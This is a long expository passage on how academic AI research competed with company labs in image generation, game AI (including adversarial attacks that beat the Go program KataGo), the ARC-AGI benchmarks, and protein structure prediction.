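Image generation looked much less promising for a university. By 2021 the best systems were diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to images and teaches a network to predict the noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps until a new image appears. Each step processes every pixel. Training the strongest models took 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 GPU, or up to about 24,000 GPU-hours, twice the median project's compute budget.

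Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noticed that much of this work went into details that people can barely see. Four of the five authors were at the universities of Munich and Heidelberg, and the fifth, Patrick Esser, was at the start-up Runway. Their method first trains an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the grid back into an image. The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from the compressed grids:

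loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

The grid z_t is a compressed image after t steps of added noise, ε is the noise, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of it. To generate an image, the model runs every step on the small grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a 256-by-256-pixel image becomes a 32-by-32 grid, with 64 times fewer positions to process. The encoder and decoder need training only once, and other researchers can reuse them.

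The team used one A100 to test how much to compress the images. They trained models that shrank each side by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, with the same number of parameters and training steps. Shrinking by 4 or 8 worked best. With little or no compression, the models learned slowly. At 32 times, the encoder discarded too much information and quality stopped improving early. In a test on filling in missing parts of photos, shrinking each side fourfold left a sixteenth of the positions but only cut the time for one pass through the data from 20.7 hours to 7.7, while also improving the results.

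The team also trained a model with 1.45 billion parameters to generate images from text, using LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. The model scored 12.6 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. OpenAI's GLIDE scored 12.2 with about four times as many parameters.

Stability AI, a London start-up, then paid for the computing to turn the method into a product, Stable Diffusion, which the Munich group and Runway helped to develop. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and its model card lists 150,000 hours on A100 GPUs, nearly 13 times what the median project has. Although the university team had reduced the computing needed for a given result, the company used far more than the amount saved to get a better one.

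Several of the researchers who developed Stable Diffusion moved to Stability AI, which released a larger model, described in *SDXL* (2023). Some of them founded Black Forest Labs in 2024. University researchers could still build on Stable Diffusion because its weights were public. At Stanford, Lvmin Zhang and colleagues built ControlNet, which lets users guide the model with a sketch, a pose or a depth map. They trained one version in five days on a single desktop GPU, and people could barely tell its images from those of a Stability AI model that had taken thousands of GPU-hours to train.

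### The main conference in 2025 and 2026

University researchers still write or co-write most papers at CVPR, the largest annual vision conference. LatticeFlow's *CVPR24 in numbers*, an automated and approximate count for 2024, found that 39% of papers had only university authors and another 28% came from universities working with companies. Three Chinese universities (Peking, Zhejiang and Tsinghua) lead the list of affiliations in Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview*, ahead of Meta. CVPR received 16,092 submissions for 2026, 24% more than the year before, and accepted about a quarter of them, according to its *Technical Program*.

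3D reconstruction and medical images were among the most popular topics at the CVPR conference in 2026, according to Robotics and Automation News' *CVPR 2026 fields 16000 paper submissions on technical advances in AI* (2026). Both suit groups with specialised knowledge or access to a hospital. The most talked-about subject was world models, which predict how a scene will change and can act as a playable video. But mlhonk, who attended and wrote the newsletter *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, saw the impressive demonstrations at company booths and little like them yet among the research posters.

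The share of academic work that builds on company models is harder to measure. In *The Map of CVPR 2026*, genawass sorted all 5,010 papers by topic and found the same kinds of pretrained network throughout, but did not count how many of these networks came from companies. Popular ones include OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. In one example of such work, a 2026 talk listed in papers.cool's *CVPR.2026*, researchers removed glare from photos, including surgical ones, by keeping a pretrained network unchanged and adding smaller parts to find and repair the glare. They lacked real training pairs, so they added artificial highlights to ordinary images.

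CVPR required authors to report the computing used for every 2026 submission, on a form that reviewers did not see. By mlhonk's account, papers that used more GPUs were much more likely to be accepted, probably because their authors could run more experiments and were more likely to find something that worked. The correlation does not prove this explanation, since groups with many GPUs also tend to have more people and experience. Almost all the award-winning papers involved a company. One award candidate, NitroGen, is an agent trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, and its authors came from Nvidia and four American universities.

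## Game AI after AlphaGo, 2016 to 2026

University researchers had written programs to play the board game Go for decades before DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, started working on the game. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess programs used hand-written rules to score the positions they searched. Go has far more moves to search, and nobody could write rules that reliably distinguished good positions from bad ones.

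### Tree search and AlphaGo

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, at the University of Lille, found a way to do without such rules. His method, Monte Carlo tree search, judges a position by playing it out many times. Each playout has four steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow the most promising moves down the tree of positions explored so far.
2. On reaching a move that is not yet in the tree, add it.
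3. From there, play random moves until the game ends.
4. Record the win or loss at every position along the path.

After thousands of playouts, the program plays the move it has tried most often. By 2013 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, could beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start.

Universities also trained some of the people who overtook them. David Silver and Aja Huang, listed first on DeepMind's AlphaGo paper, had both written doctoral theses on computer Go. In 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained a convolutional network that predicted an expert's next move 44% of the time. DeepMind's network reached 57% after three weeks of training on 50 GPUs, about twice the GPU-hours that the median academic project uses today.

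AlphaGo added two neural networks to tree search. A policy network suggests likely moves, so the search wastes fewer playouts on bad ones, and a value network estimates which player will win from a given position, without playing the game to the end. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The distributed version DeepMind described that January used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs just to choose its moves.

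AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and learned only from games against itself. It also dropped the random playouts and relied on the value network. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that a similar program uses to choose which move to follow down the tree:

score = V + 1.1 × P × √(total playouts) / (1 + N)

V is the average predicted result after the move, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of playouts that have tried it. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.55 after 81 playouts, and another has a probability of 0.3 and an average of 0.50 after 19. They score 0.63 and 0.67, so the program tries the second move next, even though its average is lower. In training, the policy network learns to imitate the results of the search and the value network learns to predict the winner, and these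 improvements make later searches better.

This takes an enormous number of games. DeepMind's next version, AlphaZero, used 5,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after training 12 agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs each. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game, after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games in ten months.

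### Rebuilding AlphaGo in the open

DeepMind explained how AlphaGo Zero worked but did not release its weights. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, estimated that recreating them on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years. His project, Leela Zero, therefore split the work among volunteers, who used their graphics cards to play the games and sent them to a server for training. The server sent back improved networks. Leela Zero became superhuman, but it took years. Facebook trained another copy, ELF OpenGo, in about two weeks with 2,000 V100 GPUs.

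David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then greatly reduced the computing power the method needed. His program, KataGo, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on about 27 V100 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's 74. KataGo's main run took about 12,300 GPU-hours, almost exactly what the median academic project has. This figure excludes the trial runs, but Wu adds that several people had already used the code to reach strong amateur level within days on a single GPU.

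Much of the saving came from learning more from each game. The value network benefits from many quick games because each game gives it only one result to learn from, while the policy network needs long searches to imitate. Wu had KataGo do a long search of 600 playouts on a quarter of its turns and a short one of 100 on the rest, and trained it only on the turns with long searches. This averages 225 playouts a turn, so the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as searching every turn at full length, with only a third fewer long searches.

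KataGo also learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the final result alone does not. Other changes gave the network a summary of the whole board, trained it to predict the opponent's reply, and made the search try some unlikely moves. KataGo removed most of those extra tries from the training data so the network did not learn to imitate them.

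Some of these improvements rely on knowledge of Go, and Wu found that they still helped at professional strength. Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that more computation would make such knowledge unnecessary, but the improvements saved computation for anyone with 27 GPUs, whether or not they would for someone with 5,000.

University groups supplied some of the ideas behind Leela Zero and KataGo, though neither was mainly a university project. A team in Taiwan had tried predicting ownership in its own program, CGI, and Wu borrowed a search setting from SAI, a mostly Italian academic project. KataGo has remained a model for small-scale work, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) calls it the closest precedent for training a chess program with limited compute. The paper also warns that the best division between long and short searches may depend on the game.

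### A Minecraft contest with a limit on compute

Another way to help small groups is to limit the computing power and data that everyone can use. In 2019 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University launched MineRL, a contest to train an agent to find a diamond in Minecraft. Entrants could use 60 million frames of recorded human play, but their agent could take only 8 million steps in the game and train for at most four days on one GPU. In the final round the organisers retrained each entry from scratch in a version of the game that looked different, so nobody could submit a network that had trained for longer.

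No entry in the first contest found a diamond. A Russian team won with an average of about 62 points, when the diamond alone was worth 1,024. A team from Huawei and Tianjin University won the next year, and Tencent won in 2021. So the limit let students compete, but companies could still win because they had more engineers and more machines for testing ideas before the official run.

OpenAI then used MineRL's software for the Minecraft agent that learned to make diamond tools. The first stage of the agent's training took about 1,600 times as many GPU-hours as the contest allowed. Brandon Houghton, one of the contest's original organisers, was on OpenAI's team. In 2023 researchers from DeepMind and the University of Toronto showed that an agent could find diamonds without any human examples. It trained on a single GPU, but took many more steps in the game than the contest allowed.

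### Generating levels

Togelius and Yannakakis chose game AI problems that large companies were not working on. One was procedural content generation, or writing programs that create parts of a game, such as its levels. In a common approach, a program starts with random levels and scores each one, for instance by checking whether a simple agent can finish it. It keeps the best levels, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. This approach depends far more on a good way of scoring levels than on GPUs.

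They also worked on player modelling, which predicts how people will behave or feel in a game. In an early study with Chris Pedersen, people played short Super Mario levels and reported which were more fun, challenging or frustrating. Small neural networks predicted frustration more accurately than fun. Such a model can then score generated levels by the experience they are likely to give a player.

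A third problem, general video game playing, is to write one program that can play games it has never seen. Diego Perez-Liebana, Togelius and others started a contest for it in 2014. In the main version, programs had 40 milliseconds to choose each move, so a large computing cluster helped little, and many entrants relied on Monte Carlo tree search.

Research outside the usual topics is hard to publish at the largest AI conferences, but Togelius and Yannakakis point out that a group can start its own venues. Game AI researchers started a yearly conference in 2005 and a journal in 2009. Togelius edited the journal's successor, *IEEE Transactions on Games*, from 2018 to 2021, and Yannakakis later took over. They also helped found the company modl.ai. They publish much less from it than from their universities but think it has influenced the games industry more directly.

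Mainstream researchers later needed generated levels for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, because an agent that trains on the same few levels can memorise them. In 2018 Niels Justesen, Togelius and colleagues found that agents trained on one level often failed on others, and that training on generated levels helped in some games. The following year OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels of a game before they could play new ones well. In 2023 DeepMind trained an agent on a vast range of generated 3D tasks, and the agent could then adapt to an unfamiliar task in minutes.

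Togelius and Yannakakis consider their choice of an obscure problem a successful gamble, and that seems fair. They had about a decade to build the methods before the large labs wanted them. But they are tenured professors describing their own success, and they don't say how many other researchers chose equally obscure problems that stayed obscure.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

By 2022 a university group had little reason to try to build a stronger Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained opponents to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The eleven researchers came mostly from MIT, Berkeley, McGill University and FAR AI, a non-profit research group. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not let their program use its weights.

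Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to a superhuman opponent and learn little, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo, which the KataGo project had published, and then against stronger ones that searched more deeply.

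The first adversary won 99.9% of games against the latest KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still in doubt, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo using 4,096 playouts a move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. With 10 million playouts, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary itself plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

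| Training | V100 GPU-days | Median academic projects |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 27,000 | 55 |
| KataGo, original main run | 513 | 1 |
| KataGo, version attacked | about 15,900 | 32 |
| Adversary that used passing | 20 | 0.04 |
| Adversary that used rings | 2,223 | 4.5 |

The second adversary used 14% as much compute as the KataGo it beat, but more than four times as much as the original KataGo. Once the trick was known, however, using it took no compute. Kellin Pelrine, an author and strong Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top KataGo bot online in over 90% of games without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

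KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring of stones, sometimes until the move before. Wang and colleagues compared nearly identical positions with and without a complete ring and found that a few parts deep in the network responded very differently. This shows where the error might arise but does not fully explain it. People can beat several other Go programs with the same trick, so the weakness is probably not unique to KataGo.

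Around the same time, DeepMind researchers attacked a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when it searched 800 playouts per move. The university team's result was more convincing, partly because it attacked a publicly available program. Anyone could check the games, and other players soon repeated the attack.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The old adversary soon won almost no games. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 playouts.

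In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by some of the same people, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on adversarial positions. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 playouts, and another used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

The team then alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. The final KataGo did well against all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, beat it 81% of the time at 512 playouts. Deeper search made that attack less effective. The team also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer adapted for images, but that version also lost to rings.

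Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely has a ring used against it, because its opponent misjudges rings in the same way. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack, so enough training might eventually make attacks impractical. Still, three serious attempts failed to remove a weakness that a person can explain to a novice.

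### ARC-AGI and the life of a benchmark

Games have also become tests of general ability. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% by brute-force search through small programs. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that winners did not improve much on this approach until 2024, when a system that also trained while taking the test reached 53.5%.

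The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, released a harder set of ARC puzzles in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1% at launch.

That score made the models look more helpless than they were. According to *Schema* (2026), the credit for each completed level is

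credit = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to 1.15

with more weight on later levels and a cap on the total. An agent that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as a person would therefore score 1%. Seeing the grid was also part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the games in short lines of text, and there Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro typically needed about as many steps per level as people did. The imitations could not reproduce all the spatial puzzles, so this is only a rough comparison.

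Scores also depended on how testers ran the models. The official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after each move. In July, OpenAI tripled one model's score by keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on a similarly adapted setup, against 62.7% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, a lot for a university group that wants to test several models repeatedly. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the first 100%, again on the adapted setup, and 70.3% on the standard one.

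Small teams did well too. The foundation also runs contests in which entries have no internet access and limited hardware. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). One entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard after nine hours on a single GPU (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). It ran a compressed version of an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, so it still depended on a company's pretraining. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, well above the 24% that won the previous year on the private test.

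ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. The winning contest entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% on the adapted setup in under six months. The ARC Prize Foundation had needed its own game studio to make the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, which it tested extensively on people. A doctoral student who spends a year building a benchmark could now see models solve it in less than a year.

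A short-lived benchmark can still be worth building if it settles a question quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 did by showing how much a model gains from keeping its reasoning. But a group that wants to use a benchmark for years has to keep making harder versions, which suits an organisation with permanent staff better than a student who needs to graduate. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

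## Protein structure prediction and DeepMind's two contest wins, 2018 to 2021

After Go, DeepMind took on protein structure prediction, a problem biologists had studied for about fifty years. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the order of the amino acids, called the sequence. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 they had billions of sequences but the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins.

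### A blind contest every two years

Early prediction methods often looked good in their inventors' papers and then failed on other proteins. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to test these methods. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020), the organisers collect about 100 proteins, or parts of proteins, whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. Teams receive the sequences and have several weeks to predict the shapes. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made each prediction.

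The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* defines it, is the average of the four percentages:

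GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If the percentages are 40, 65, 85 and 98, the prediction scores their average, 72. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who has also entered the contest, gives a rough guide to the scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random guesses score about 20, a roughly correct layout about 50 and an accurate one about 70. Predictions score above 90 only when the small details are right too.

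### The academic ideas behind AlphaFold

The first AlphaFold relied on two ideas from universities. One was to look for amino acids that evolve together. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits next to a negatively charged one in the folded protein, though they are far apart along the chain. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel each other, and the protein may not fold unless the other becomes positive. Pairs that change together are therefore probably neighbours, and a program can find them by lining up related sequences from many species, which is called an alignment. From about 2011, several academic groups used alignments to predict which pairs were in contact, usually meaning within 8 Å.

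The other idea was to clean up these predictions with a neural network. The links between all pairs of amino acids form a grid, much like an image, so networks designed for image recognition can process it. Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago showed in 2016 that this worked well. Weeks before the 2018 contest results, Xu published a version that predicted the distance between each pair instead of just whether they touched.

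DeepMind had arrived at distances too, apparently independently. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, describe a network that divides the range from 2 to 22 Å into 64 steps and gives each pair a probability for each step. Xu's program kept only the most likely distance, but DeepMind used all the probabilities to score any candidate shape:

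V = − sum over pairs of log [P(d | sequence, alignment) / P(d | length)]

Here d is the distance between two amino acids in the candidate shape, and the bottom probability is how common that distance is in proteins of the same length. A distance ten times more likely in this protein than in general lowers V by about 2.3. The program starts with a rough shape and repeatedly adjusts the angles along the chain to lower V. Other groups built shapes from fragments by making thousands of random changes. DeepMind did the same until it found, partway through the contest, that the simpler method of adjusting angles worked better.

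AlphaFold came first of 98 groups in the 2018 contest. It accurately predicted the overall shape of 24 of 43 pieces of protein with little or no resemblance to any known structure. The next-best group, led by Yang Zhang at the University of Michigan, did so for 14. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, estimated that this advance was about 1.8 times the recent rate of progress between contests.

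University groups' methods were not far behind DeepMind's. A team mostly from the University of Missouri came third. In *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) attribute the team's result to deep learning and distance prediction. David Jones, one of AlphaFold's authors, worked at University College London and the Francis Crick Institute.

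### What changed in AlphaFold2

DeepMind tried to improve the 2018 system, got stuck and designed a new one. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how it works:

1. The program collects an alignment of related sequences and, where they exist, the known shapes of similar proteins.
2. The network keeps one table for the alignment and another for every pair of amino acids. It passes information between them in 48 rounds. The 2018 system had reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs before the network saw it.
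3. The network updates the pairs in triangles. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. This helps it avoid sets of distances that no real object could have.
4. A final part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place.
5. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process, making four passes in all.

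In 2018 DeepMind trained its network to predict distances between amino acids and left the folding to a separate program. Its 2020 network produced the protein's shape itself, so training could adjust every part of the network to make the final shape more accurate. AlQuraishi and another academic group had already built networks that predicted shape directly from sequence, but these used less evolutionary information and were not competitive.

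DeepMind also expanded its training data with predicted structures. It trained a first network on known structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4, and AlQuraishi reports that it was best on 88 of 97 targets. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best method. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second. On moderately difficult proteins, AlphaFold2 typically scored about 90 and the best of the other teams about 75. The assessors rated the targets the hardest of recent contests. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

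Moult said the problem was solved "in some sense". His statement applied to single protein chains with enough known relatives. AlphaFold2 did not show how a chain folds over time, and it struggled with proteins whose shape depends on other proteins attached to them.

### How much of it was compute?

DeepMind published enough detail to estimate how much computing its final training runs used. The figures for AlphaFold2 rely on the company's own conversion, which equates 128 TPU cores with 100 to 200 GPUs.

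| Training run | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours | Median academic projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, one network | 8 GPUs | 5 days | 960 | 0.08 |
| Baker's or Zhang's group, 2020 | about 4 GPUs | about 2 weeks | about 1,300 | 0.1 |
| AlphaFold2, one model | 128 TPU cores | 11 days | 26,000–53,000 | 2–4.5 |

Many universities could have trained DeepMind's 2018 network. DeepMind averaged the predictions of four such networks, and even training all four would have been well within the computing resources of the median academic project. But AlphaFold2 needed 25 to 50 times as many processors as the best university groups used, and DeepMind trained five models for the contest.

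These figures leave out the failed experiments, and DeepMind gave no total. A doctoral student in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, writing in *CASP14* (2020), guessed that the whole project used several million dollars' worth of computing. The student also estimated that a test that took Baker's group a month might take DeepMind a few hours. This speed probably mattered a lot. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind probably wouldn't have found even the simple ideas in its 2018 system if it hadn't been able to try and discard many complicated ones quickly.

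Some of the computing DeepMind used in the 2020 contest turned out to be unnecessary. It used 5 to 40 GPUs for hours or days on each protein, which puzzled AlQuraishi. Jumper and colleagues later found that they could make the network eight times as fast, with almost no loss of accuracy, if they stopped averaging over repeated runs.

DeepMind (2020) listed its inputs on its contest slides and noted that all were public. Private data therefore does not explain the win, though it might have with Google's 300 million labelled photos. The inputs included the Protein Data Bank, a collection of about 170,000 structures that came mostly from academic labs. Because taxpayers had funded so much of this work, the Oxford student questioned whether Google's parent company should profit from the result. The student also suggested that universities might have to buy hardware together, as physicists did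 at CERN.

AlQuraishi put more weight on the people and how DeepMind organised them. The researchers were experienced professionals who stayed for years, had little administrative work and pursued one goal, whereas university labs constantly lose trained students and postdocs. Eighteen people shared first authorship of the AlphaFold2 contest abstract, which few university labs could have arranged.

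AlQuraishi also saw a drawback to working this way. If the research had taken ten years, several labs would have published ideas, some of them useful for other problems. Instead, DeepMind published one polished result, and he expected academics to struggle to publish a different solution to the same problem.

### An indictment of academic science

AlQuraishi's 2018 essay called AlphaFold's first win a serious indictment of academic science. Dozens of groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, had lost to a team of about ten. He partly blamed the contest's two-year cycle, because groups kept their methods secret until the results came out. He thought that Xu's better distance predictions combined with Zhang's better folding program might have rivalled AlphaFold, but neither group had the other's work. He wanted groups to test methods on shared datasets between contests and release their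 code. He also wanted universities to employ well-paid software engineers, who were almost entirely absent from academic labs.

AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies. They had huge workforces and, in some cases, large private collections of protein structures, yet they had let an outsider take the lead on a problem much closer to their business than to Google's. He asked readers to imagine a drug company entering the ImageNet contest and beating every technology company. The comparison is a little unfair, because technology companies can use better image recognition directly in their products. In his 2020 essay, AlQuraishi wrote that structure prediction would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, since most of the cost comes later in development. He still thought the companies should have funded it, to attract good researchers.

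Xu, however, told Scientific American that DeepMind's 2018 approach had been broadly similar to those of other teams using AI. That comment defends the academics' ideas, but it also supports AlQuraishi's complaint, since they had most of the ingredients and failed to combine them. AlQuraishi credited about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas and half to engineering, and expected academics to catch up quickly. Before the next contest, Baker's group and its collaborators published trRosetta, which was smaller and more accurate than the 2018 AlphaFold.

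### AlQuraishi's advice after AlphaFold2

By 2020 AlQuraishi thought that the core of the field had been "blown to pieces". The last section of his second essay, "Academic Research in a New Age", tries to work out what DeepMind would do next. He reasoned that the company liked publicity and problems with a clear measure of success. It also needed plenty of representative data, and preferred problems where machine learning was the hard part. Protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, met most of these conditions. From this he drew advice for academics:

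- Publish between contests. A paper that comes out alongside DeepMind's results will get little attention, and trRosetta had avoided this.
- Build general tools. A group can still work on complexes, but it should avoid spending years on specialised software that would be useless for anything else if DeepMind got there first.
- Consider problems with messy data. Data on how drug-like molecules bind to proteins is scattered and often secret, so he expected DeepMind to solve only parts of that problem.
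- Work on questions that still need defining. Nobody has one agreed measure of what a protein's "function" is, so there is no leaderboard to win.
- Study how proteins fold over time. There was hardly any experimental data to test against, and DeepMind had already claimed the main prize. He thought academics would be safe here for at least five years.
- Be honest about motives. People who love the puzzle can carry on. People who love competition have a bigger rival, though losing repeatedly may stop being fun. People who mainly want to be useful should choose a neglected problem, because DeepMind will probably solve the ones it picks.

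AlQuraishi chose the last option for his own work. He also expected DeepMind to become less frightening as it ran out of big, well-defined problems and split its team among smaller ones.

Much of this was guesswork about one company's plans. He was right that complexes would come next, but too optimistic about drug-like molecules, which DeepMind's AlphaFold3 later covered. He had also observed that journals in biology and machine learning reward the best score over new ideas, so researchers who follow his advice to avoid leaderboards may avoid competing with DeepMind but still find their work hard to publish.

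### RoseTTAFold

Baker's lab competed directly with DeepMind anyway. It had few details of DeepMind's method, because the company's talk at the contest meeting was vague. AlQuraishi said the talk "barely resembled a methods talk". *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five clues that the lab took from the talk. DeepMind had used raw alignments, replaced convolution with attention, and passed information back and forth between sequences and distances. It had also refined the atoms' positions with a network that works the same way however the protein is rotated, and trained the whole system together.

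The team tried many combinations of these ideas. A network with two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, was considerably better than trRosetta. The team then added a third track for positions in space, so that information could flow among all three throughout the network. AlphaFold2 used positions only after it had finished processing the sequences and distances. The three-track version, RoseTTAFold, did better than the two-track version trained on the same data.

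The GPUs had too little memory to train the network on large proteins whole, so the team trained it on pairs of separate stretches from a chain, with 260 amino acids in each pair. Combining the predictions for many pairs gave a more accurate model of the full protein than predicting it all at once. This method also trained the network to handle gaps in the chain, so the team tried giving it two different proteins, and in many cases it correctly predicted how they fitted together. The memory limit had therefore helped lead the lab to the problem that AlQuraishi expected DeepMind to tackle next.

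On the 2020 contest proteins, RoseTTAFold was more accurate than the leading university entries but less accurate than AlphaFold2. The lab already knew the contest results when it made this comparison, so a blind test was more convincing. CAMEO runs such tests continuously, evaluating prediction servers on new structures as experimenters submit them. In May and June 2021, RoseTTAFold beat all the other CAMEO servers on 69 medium and hard proteins.

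After an hour and a half of database searches, one version of RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes to predict the structure of a protein with fewer than 400 amino acids on an RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card. Baek and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap in accuracy between RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold2 could come from their smaller models, differences in design, or DeepMind's use of more computing power per protein.

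RoseTTAFold is the best evidence on how much compute mattered. Within about eight months of DeepMind's second win, Baker's university lab closed much of the gap in accuracy using far less hardware. But the lab knew roughly which ideas worked because DeepMind had already found out. Baker's lab was also one of the strongest in the field, so an ordinary group could not have counted on doing the same.

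The RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold2 papers both came out on 15 July 2021, and DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and weights. DeepMind's release of the 2018 system had left out the code that prepared the network's inputs, and the Oxford group had tried and failed to get meaningful results. The same group wrote in *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021) that anyone could now run the program on any protein. The network takes about a minute on one V100 GPU for a chain of 384 amino acids, not counting the database searches.

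RoseTTAFold was therefore the best public program only briefly, though it had already helped experimenters solve four structures that earlier methods could not, and Baker's lab later used it to design new proteins. A small lab could now use the most accurate predictor without training anything, so it had much less reason to build another one for single chains. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that the share of single-chain predictions within 1 Å of the experimental backbone did not rise over the next two contests, probably because the predictions were already about as accurate as the experiments. But DeepMind had not released AlphaFold2's training code, so academics who wanted to retrain it had to write their own, in a project called OpenFold.

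## What protein scientists did once AlphaFold2 was public, 2021 to 2026

From July 2021, any biologist could run AlphaFold2 or look up its predictions for free. DeepMind and a European public institute put about 350,000 predicted structures online that month and expanded the collection to more than 200 million by July 2022. Academic groups that had specialised in predicting the structures of single protein chains now needed other problems. Some used their networks to design new proteins, others rebuilt the software that DeepMind had not released, and many moved on to molecules that AlphaFold2 predicted badly.

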